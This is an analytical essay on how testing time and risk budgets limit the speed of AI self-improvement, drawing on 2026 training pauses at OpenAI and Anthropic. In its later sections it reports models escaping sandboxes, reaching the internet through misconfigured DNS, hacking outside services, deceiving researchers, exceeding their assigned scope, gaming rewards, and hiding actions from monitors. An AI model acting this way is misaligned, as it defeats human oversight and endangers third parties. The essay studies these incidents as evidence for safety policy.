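Here s is the share of cycles that end in an adopted improvement, G is the factor by which that improvement multiplies capability, D is design time (including any training) and T is test time. The logarithm, ln, turns gains that multiply into gains that add.

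Suppose a cycle consists of ten weeks of design and four weeks of testing. If half the cycles succeed, and each success raises capability by 10 per cent, the system improves by about 19 per cent a year. If AI then makes design 100 times faster, but testing takes as long as before, a cycle takes 4.1 weeks instead of 14. The process runs only 3.4 times as fast, and the system improves by about 83 per cent a year. Even instant design would make the process only 3.5 times as fast. The part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole job can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

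A speed-up of 3.4 is still large, since it would fit a decade of progress into about three years.

The formula treats a failed cycle only as lost time, which is right if the tests catch every bad change. Suppose the developer cuts testing from four weeks to one, and in one cycle out of five the weaker tests let through a change that lowers capability by 10 per cent. If half the cycles still succeed, the system improves about twice as fast as it would with full testing, because it completes nearly four times as many cycles. It would improve more slowly than with full testing only if more than about a third of all cycles let through such a change.

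A developer who wants the fastest growth therefore has little reason to spend four weeks looking for ordinary regressions. The stronger reason for long tests is that a critical failure could end the growth. So testing limits the safe speed much more than the actual speed, unless whoever runs the process chooses to wait for the results.

### Which tests need calendar time?

Many tests can run in parallel. An agent that edits its harness after every 200 tasks might need six million test tasks per version to stay within a strict risk budget. If each task takes an hour, 10,000 machines would finish them in 25 days, and a million machines would finish them in six hours. The cost of the machines limits the speed of such testing, so a developer with more money can go faster.

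If a single task takes a week, extra machines cannot finish it sooner. R&D World, a trade magazine, describes a 2026 study in which AI agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished research paper. The paper's original authors then graded the results. A thousand agents working at once would still take six days, and people would then have a thousand results to grade.

Developers can also run out of tasks hard enough to test their models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An acceptance gate has a similar problem if the incumbent and the candidate both complete nearly every task,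 because the scores no longer show which is better.

Those 16 hours are a person's working time, and a model may finish much sooner, so the main difficulty is preparing the tests. To find out that a task takes a person a month, someone has to spend a month on it or estimate the time. Testers can do this in advance if they can foresee what the next versions will be able to do. If the time horizon doubled every month, timing a person on a long enough task would soon take longer than the next version took to arrive.

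Other faults take time to appear. One of Anthropic's bugs affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and testers can reproduce that condition in seconds by moving a computer's clock forward. But finding out whether a chatbot's flattery makes users more dependent on it after six months takes six months, unless simulated users react as real ones would. Drug trials and tests of new chips have similar delays.

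*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, notes that designing a better harness can take seconds, while better pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months and a successor to the machinery that prints the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest of these cycles change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its own harness around the same model would probably run out of improvements. The changes that are quickest to test may therefore be unable to sustain an explosion by themselves.

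Testing slows the process mainly through the part that needs calendar time. The table uses the same 14-week cycle and assumes everything else becomes 100 times faster.

| Testing that needs calendar time | Length of new cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 100 times |
| 1 day | 2 days | 50 times |
| 1 week | 8 days | 12 times |
| 2 weeks | 15 days | 6.6 times |
| 4 weeks | 29 days | 3.4 times |

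Developers can avoid some of this delay by testing many candidates against the current system at once. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being an improvement, testing 22 independent candidates gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the developer adopts at most one improvement per cycle, growth per cycle is about nine times what it would be with a single candidate. Testing more than 22 adds little unless the developer can combine several improvements.

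Developers can also start on the next version before the tests of the last one finish. Suppose design takes a tenth of a week, testing takes four weeks and each version has a 5 per cent chance of failing. A developer who waited for every result would need 82 weeks to adopt 19 versions. One who kept building on untested versions, and went back whenever a test failed, would need about ten weeks on average, including about four weeks spent on work that was discarded because it built on a failed version.

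This is much faster, but it gives up some of the tests' protection. If each new version designs the next, dozens of untested versions will have been at work before the first test result arrives, and any of them could cause a critical failure. It is safer to let the last version that passed its tests do the design work. Research then continues during testing, but the benefit of a more capable designer arrives four weeks late.

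### Many small steps or a few large ones

A thousandfold gain takes 73 steps of 10 per cent each, or 10 doublings. Training efficiency has improved by about this much before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months.

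If every step needs the same calendar time for testing, large steps are much faster:

| Calendar time for tests in each cycle | 10 doublings | 73 steps of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 10 weeks |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 1.4 years |
| 4 weeks | 40 weeks | 5.6 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 37 years |

*Least time for a thousandfold gain if design takes no time, every cycle succeeds and each cycle waits for its tests.*

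If a process needs ten doublings, a week of testing per cycle would rule out a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense (days at most), but not a moderate one. However, the formula does not limit the gain from one step, so a single discovery that produced a thousandfold gain would need only one round of tests.

The number of steps also depends on how progress is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Unlike a thousandfold gain in training efficiency, a thousandfold gain in intelligence may not have a clear meaning.

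Small steps save time only if each takes less than about a seventh as long as a doubling. That is possible when a small change needs a much shorter test. But to keep the total risk within 1 per cent, each of the 73 small steps can have a risk of only about one in 7,300, compared with one in 1,000 for each of ten doublings.

Developers don't have to test every small change separately. In *autoresearch*, a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, agents make changes to a training program and keep those that help. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the blogger bhavsarpratik, reports that the agents tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent each on average. If a test took a day, testing all 700 changes one after another would take nearly two years. Testing only the 20 they kept would take 20 days,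 and testing those 20 together would take one day.

If the combined test fails, the developer can find a single bad change in about five more tests by testing half of the changes, then half of those that could still be at fault, and so on. This is harder when the fault comes from an interaction between several changes. If each surviving change gives a 0.6 per cent gain, a thousandfold gain would take about 1,200 surviving changes and 41,000 attempts, so a process that relied on such small gains would need a way to reject failures using very little time and compute.

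Large steps make the incumbent's safety record weaker evidence about the candidate, because a candidate twice as capable will do things the incumbent never did. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that larger jumps between releases would also take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate power.

### Arguments for a strong limit

*Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI models already help to build their successors, but predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential because the process loses efficiency as it grows. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. Thousands of copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, so adding more copies soon helps very little. Companies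 are also unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of computing for AI to run experiments from start to finish.

Post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one. The essay, which is mostly about friction in research, claims that over 90 per cent of the challenge at this stage is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. If so, developers need broad tests and must run them many times to confirm such small gains.

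Even so, with a constant test time, the formula still gives exponential growth, but at a lower rate. Growth would become linear only if the proportional gains shrank or the cycles lengthened as fast as capability rose, so that a four-week cycle took 40 weeks once the system was ten times as capable. Turchin and Denkenberger claim that complex systems need far more testing, which would lengthen the cycles, but they had no data on how quickly the need grows. The essay relies on experience of building models and gives no rates either.

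The 700-fold gain in training efficiency counts somewhat against the linear prediction, because laboratories achieved it despite slow experiments and disputes over resources. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, the number of researchers and the amount of computing also grew roughly threefold a year in recent years. The record therefore shows that exponential progress can continue despite these obstacles while companies keep adding people and machines, but it does not show that AI could keep up the same pace without that growth.

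In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm, because testers can't anticipate all the conditions in which people will use a complex model. Their example is the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

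Narayanan and Kapoor's best case for a limit on improvement itself is self-driving cars. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, completed a similar process in hours. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays when AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, because societies will not allow those experiments to grow quickly.

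This argument applies to an intelligence explosion only if AI needs such experience to become better at AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case for slow effects on society would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* likewise attributes the delay between a new capability and its economic impact to companies having to build products, change how people work and deal with regulation. A laboratory that uses its own model to write training code avoids most of these delays.

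In his slides, Narayanan argues that models have finished learning from the internet and now need to learn by doing, so slow adoption will also slow innovation. That is plausible for medicine or management, where results come from the outside world, but less so for programming, where a computer can check many results in seconds. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement would also follow the usual pattern of slow diffusion.

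The forecasting group AI Futures Project, which expects self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent developing self-driving cars reflect how much data current AI needs, and future systems may need less. It adds that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that AI laboratories are lightly regulated and quick to use their own models.

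This is a good answer about actual speed but a weaker one about safe speed, because learning to drive is a different task from showing that a driver rarely kills anyone. A teenager who passes a driving test after 20 hours of practice has provided almost no statistical evidence about fatal accidents, and society accepts the risk. Better data efficiency might let an AI learn to drive in 20 hours too, but it would not reduce the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

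### Arguments for a weak limit

If AI speeds up design, it may speed up testing too, because models can write test cases, build simulations and review code. In the 14-week example, making design 100 times faster gives a total speed-up of 3.4, but making tests ten times faster as well raises it to 28. Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up testing. Automated review grew rapidly at the company that He and colleagues studied, and a newer Claude model found a bug that its predecessor had missed. But both cases concern code review, and neither shows that AI can find rare faults reliably or shorten tests that depend on people.

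*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a stronger case because it assumes that some delay will remain. It defines the generation time as the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability keeps rising without limit as the number of cycles increases.

In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they are doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the next one year, then six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the times shrank more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit, and capability would stay finite at every date.

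If testing prevents any cycle from taking less than a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After about four years, capability grows roughly 4,000-fold a year. With a minimum of one year per cycle, it would only double each year. Any minimum cycle time prevents capability from becoming infinite, but whether its growth is manageable depends on how long the minimum is and how much each cycle gains.

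Even a modest speed-up could be dangerous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that if AI progress became ten times faster, without accelerating further, a decade's worth of change would happen in a year. In the 14-week cycle, a developer could reach that speed even if one week of testing could not be shortened.

Forecasts of rapid progress can be compatible with a limit from testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects a model to train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, though not in 2026. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he says this will be easier to demonstrate with smaller models, because frontier models cost much more and depend on the hard work of many people. Smaller models also allow more cycles and tests for the same money, so an early demonstration with a small model would be weak evidence of how fast a laboratory could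 safely replace its best model.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR survey about effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8 per cent. A tripling would be just within the 3.5-fold limit in the example, even if nobody shortened the tests.

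### Do growth models include testing?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate even if companies added no more people or computers. In their main model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself.

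They estimate the elasticities as follows:

- *Algorithmic efficiency in response to research effort* is about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- *Capability in response to algorithmic efficiency* is about 6.5. They base their measure of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- *Research effort in response to capability* is unknown. It must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product to exceed 1.

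On this scale, the threshold is reached if a model one ECI point better than its predecessor makes AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

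They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but stress that the calculation is very rough and that the loop seems to be strengthening. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. So the result is not evidence that such acceleration is far away.

Their equations have no separate term for test time or failed cycles. Their discussion of bottlenecks comes closest to covering these, since researchers need computing power for experiments. An estimate they cite puts 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 into training runs that did not directly produce a released model. Most of this was presumably exploration, not safety testing, but it shows how much of AI research already consists of trying things out.

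They also expect AI to help most where verifying results takes few resources, as in making models run more efficiently, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. This could produce a period of rapid growth that ends when the slower work becomes the bottleneck. In one of their examples, the total computing required is the sum of what two necessary processes use. If only one process keeps improving, further improvements eventually barely reduce the total, just as faster design eventually saves little time if testing takes as long as before.

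Test time can be added to the condition for an accelerating feedback loop. If design and testing happen one after the other, and AI speeds up only design, the loop's strength must be multiplied by design's share of the cycle, D/(D + T), where D is design time and T is test time. That share starts at 71 per cent in the 14-week example and falls to 2.4 per cent once design is 100 times faster. A loop that would have a strength of 2 without testing stops accelerating when testing takes more than half of each cycle, because its strength is then below 1. Progress would continue, but its growth rate would no longer rise by itself.

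Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes both a delay and a loss of gains along the way. His condition for self-amplifying progress is that

R = χa/σ

is greater than 1. Here a measures how strongly a gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. The share of the potential gain that survives evaluation, integration and the rest of the development process is χ.

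The delay τ between making an improvement and gaining research productivity from it affects how quickly a small lead grows, but not whether R exceeds 1. As research gets faster, the lead's growth rate approaches a maximum of ln(R)/τ. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, a small lead can at most double every six months.

This result differs from the one where testing stops all other work. In Burtsev's model, research continues while improvements pass through the pipeline, so a delay postpones their benefit without using up research time. A laboratory could come close to this by using its last tested model for research while it tests the next one.

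The share of potential gains that survives can determine whether amplification happens. If R is 1.5 when 80 per cent survives, it falls to 0.94 when only 50 per cent does. A strict acceptance gate that rejects many real improvements could keep a system below the threshold, while a slow gate that passes them would only slow amplification. Burtsev has no measurements of this share and assumes that it is 50 per cent now and rises as AI becomes more capable.

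His simulations suggest that a delay may achieve little when feedback is strong. He measures the time between two capability thresholds, which he labels artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. The interval is 72 years with no feedback, and 0.45 years with a six-month delay and the strongest feedback he considers. It can be shorter than the delay because gains from earlier improvements are already feeding into research by then, so the system does not have to wait for a complete new cycle between the thresholds.

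A shorter delay also matters less than stronger feedback in Burtsev's scenarios with several competing developers. Closed laboratories with a delay of 0.3 years take 6.1 years to go from one threshold to the other. Developers who share their improvements take 2.8 years, despite a delay of 0.5 years and less research effort. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanisms and does not offer the dates as forecasts.

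| Model | Cycle or test time | Failed cycles or lost gains | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | No separate term | No separate term | No |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | Generation time, which can change | No | No |
| Burtsev | Delay before gains return | Share of gains that survive | No |

None of these models includes p, the risk of a critical failure in each cycle, so their growth curves describe only the cases in which the process survives. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions that one unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors, but leaves this danger out of its equations. If p is 1 per cent, a process that needs 73 steps for a thousandfold gain has only a 48 per cent chance of completing them without a critical failure, compared with 90 per cent for a process that needs ten steps.

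## Will developers and AI systems keep to the safe speed?

The arithmetic does not force anyone to choose a small risk budget or keep to it. A developer who skips the tests goes faster until something breaks, which may take dozens of cycles if the risk is 1 per cent per cycle. Whether testing limits the speed of self-improvement in practice therefore depends on what the people or systems in charge stand to gain and lose.

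### How much risk is worth taking?

Take a decision-maker who cares only about expected capability and who loses everything if a critical failure happens. Let present capability be 1. A modification raises it to 1 + g with probability 1 − p and reduces it to zero with probability p. Adopting the modification is better on average if (1 − p)(1 + g) is greater than 1, which means

p < g/(1 + g).

A risk-neutral decision-maker considers only the average outcome. If failure means losing everything, such a decision-maker would accept a chance of failure of up to 9.1 per cent for a gain of 10 per cent, and up to 50 per cent for a doubling.

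Suppose each step gains 10 per cent and has a 5 per cent chance of critical failure. A risk-neutral decision-maker takes every step. After 20 steps, a surviving process is 6.7 times as capable as at the start, but the chance of surviving that long is only 36 per cent. Expected capability is the product of the two, or 2.4 times the starting level. After 100 steps, expected capability is about 80 times the starting level, but the chance of survival is 0.6 per cent. To keep the total risk over 20 steps within 1 per cent, the chance of critical failure at each step could be at most about 0.05 per cent, a hundredth of what this decision-maker accepts.

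For someone who always goes up to the limit, taking fewer, larger steps doesn't change the chance of surviving to a given total gain. At the limit, the chance of surviving each step is exactly 1/(1 + g), so the chance of surviving to a thousandfold gain is about one in a thousand, whether it takes 73 steps of 10 per cent or ten doublings.

Most people would be more cautious. If a decision-maker values four times the capability only twice as much, with value growing as the square root of capability, the highest risk they would accept for a 10 per cent gain falls to 4.7 per cent. They would refuse the steps in the example but accept the same steps at a risk of 4 per cent each, which would give them a 1.7 per cent chance of surviving a hundred steps. Someone who valued every doubling equally would refuse any chance of losing everything.

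### What waiting costs

The rule compares adopting a candidate with keeping the incumbent permanently, but a developer can also test for longer. If four more weeks of tests would lower p from 5 to 1 per cent, they are worthwhile as long as the delay loses less than about 4 per cent of the system's total expected benefits. A developer with no rivals who expects ten years of steady benefits loses less than 1 per cent of them by waiting four weeks, so the tests are worthwhile.

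If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of taking the whole market during those four weeks, the developer expects to lose more by waiting than the tests would save. It therefore skips them, even though p, the gain and the tests are unchanged. The rival has the same reason to skip its own tests, and if both do, neither gains a lead and both run the higher risk. They would keep their positions at lower risk if both waited, but neither can bring that about alone.

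Developers also don't bear all the harm. Suppose a critical failure would harm other people nine times as much as it harms the developer, and that only the developer gains from a success. Counting everyone's losses lowers the largest acceptable p for a 10 per cent gain from 9.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. If other people gained from success in the same proportion as they lost from failure, the limit would stay at 9.1 per cent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company.

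Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which has to prevent a race to the bottom. Anthropic wants an industry-wide mechanism that is lawful and verifiable. Verification matters because a developer who suspects that a rival is skipping its tests has almost as much reason to skip its own as one who knows it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), also asks for mandatory national safety requirements and says that no company can meet the challenge alone. Both companies would lose less under a rule that also bound their rivals than by slowing down alone, so their support for such a rule fits the example but is not evidence that they would slow down without it.

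A firm with much to lose has a selfish reason to be careful. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. If a model that is 10 per cent more capable would add only 1 per cent to a company's value, then g for its owners is 1 per cent, and the largest p they should accept also falls to 1 per cent. That is still ten times the 0.1 per cent per cycle allowed by a 1 per cent risk budget spread over ten cycles. A company that is falling behind has less to lose and may accept a much higher risk.

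### Would an AI system be more careful?

An AI system that controls its own modifications might be more patient than any company. If it had no rivals and its plans extended over centuries, a year of testing would barely delay them, while a critical failure would end them. Competition could remove that patience, as Turchin and Denkenberger expected. A short future could also remove it, because a system that its developers will replace within months loses little if a risky modification fails and may never benefit from waiting.

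For now people set the limits, so it matters more whether AI agents respect them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of very hard or impossible hacking exercises, in which an agent could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56 per cent of tests. Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, never did. By the rule of three, the upper limit this result puts on Astra's true rate of such attempts depends on the number of tests.

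Agents can also reason their way past a limit. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar quotes the company's account of an incident involving its model Mythos 5. The model worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An agent that gets around a restriction to finish a task might get around an acceptance gate for the same reason, although neither case involved an agent deciding how fast to improve itself.

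### Training pauses and a withheld model in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their most advanced models in 2026. Most of this work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Developers call a practice task and its scoring an environment.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
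| Anthropic: changes to its RL environments | Faults were outpacing review | About a month, from April | Repaired environments returned after new checks |
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | July attack on Hugging Face; signs of critical hacking ability in Astra | Two weeks | Training resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
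| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Claude models had entered real systems without permission | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not stay within its instructions reliably enough | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

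Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the July attack, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives another reason for the August pause: early evidence that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems by itself.

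The pause was partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued while engineers isolated the training systems and extended the monitoring. On 1 September, after the largest run had restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some small experiments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading laboratory has committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

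The September pause began with a smaller breach. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training used misconfigured DNS, the internet's address system, to get round the network restrictions. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that an OpenAI monitoring model detected this.

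OpenAI then sent teams of agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training with no internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. The number of flaws the exercise found is good evidence that the pause was needed, but much weaker evidence that none remain.

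Both pauses began after a model had already escaped. A developer who kept to a risk budget would slow down beforehand, and OpenAI came closer to that with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it withheld before release. It had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update only after users had it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing the New York Times, similarly reports that the model fell short of safety standards. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying, according to Bloomberg, that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done.

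OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and accepted a replacement within two months. Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the replacement is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, so it may shorten later development cycles.

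### When testing could not keep up

Anthropic's freeze in April is the clearest real example of the engineering objection. The company was creating RL environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to judge each one that the checks flagged. Some runs had also accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

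Anthropic tested what happens without such checks by training a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had not misbehaved to that degree before this training. Because all 80 environments were faulty, the experiment does not show how much harm a normal mixture of sound and faulty environments would do, but it gives developers who fear a critical failure a reason to run the checks.

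Those checks did not prevent the incidents that led to the summer pause. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk environments while it built a program to detect escape attempts, and at the end of August some were still waiting for manual review or a newer version of the program. The Office of Rep. Casar points out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Even a willing developer cannot slow down in response to a failure that nobody has noticed. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and later acknowledged that it had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits.

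### From promises to pause to safety cases

A developer can try to resist competitive pressure by deciding in advance when it will stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if protections are insufficient. But a company can usually change its own promise. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that it rolled back this promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. In explaining the change, Anthropic raised the case of one developer pausing to add safety measures, the same problem the developer faces in the four-week example.

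Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Goals like these can guide a company's work without requiring it to stop if it misses one. Under this weaker promise, Anthropic still paused some training that summer, but it had to decide on each pause at the time, when competition makes waiting hardest.

OpenAI has moved towards requiring safety evidence before training continues. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as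 a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries where failures can kill people, and OpenAI's proposal extends them from deployment to training. This extension suits self-improvement because a candidate can do harm before it reaches the acceptance gate. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

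By November, part of the proposal was in use. The Insider reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and that a central system can stop such a task within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before internal use and again before release, and that the new requirements slow the pace of releases.

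How much safety cases slow self-improvement depends on what counts as enough evidence. If a safety case had to rule out rare critical failures by testing alone, it could need millions of clean runs. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A looser standard is easier to meet, but a company under pressure could loosen it further. OpenAI's safeguards against this are internal. Its own advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

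### How much time did the pauses cost?

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all its research had stopped for that long during one 14-week cycle of design and testing, the process would have run at about 80 per cent of its normal speed. The real loss was probably smaller, because much of the work continued and the company would have needed some of the repairs anyway. Some projects lost more time. The largest RL run stayed on hold for at least ten days after the two-week pause ended.

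Safety measures also take computing power and staff time, which a count of days does not include. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the models it covers. With a fixed number of machines, this leaves roughly 17 per cent less computing for the monitored work in every cycle, whereas a pause happens once. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training and stopped developing most new product features. It also discarded three days of training on one model in February after the model began to game its rewards.

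Safety work can delay a laboratory by weeks, as these cases show. We can't tell whether either company kept to a safe speed, because neither has published the total risk it is willing to accept or an estimate of p.

Capability indices up to September 2026 cannot yet show whether the delays slowed progress. An index such as the ECI rates a model once people can test it, usually at release, so a delay in training affects only the scores of later models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, before the second pause began. The effect would also be hard to detect, because on an index that rises by 15 points a year, 25 days of progress is about one point, and new models arrive at irregular intervals and often raise the best score by more than that.

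Indices of released models also miss what laboratories use internally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. A company can use such a model for research, so self-improvement can continue while the index stays flat. The index can also keep rising after a company pauses training, if the company releases models it had already finished.

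GPT-6.2 Astra is the first flagship model OpenAI has released since both pauses. InfoCity reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used, at less than a third of the cost. Nobody knows what it would have scored, or when it would have come out, without the pauses.
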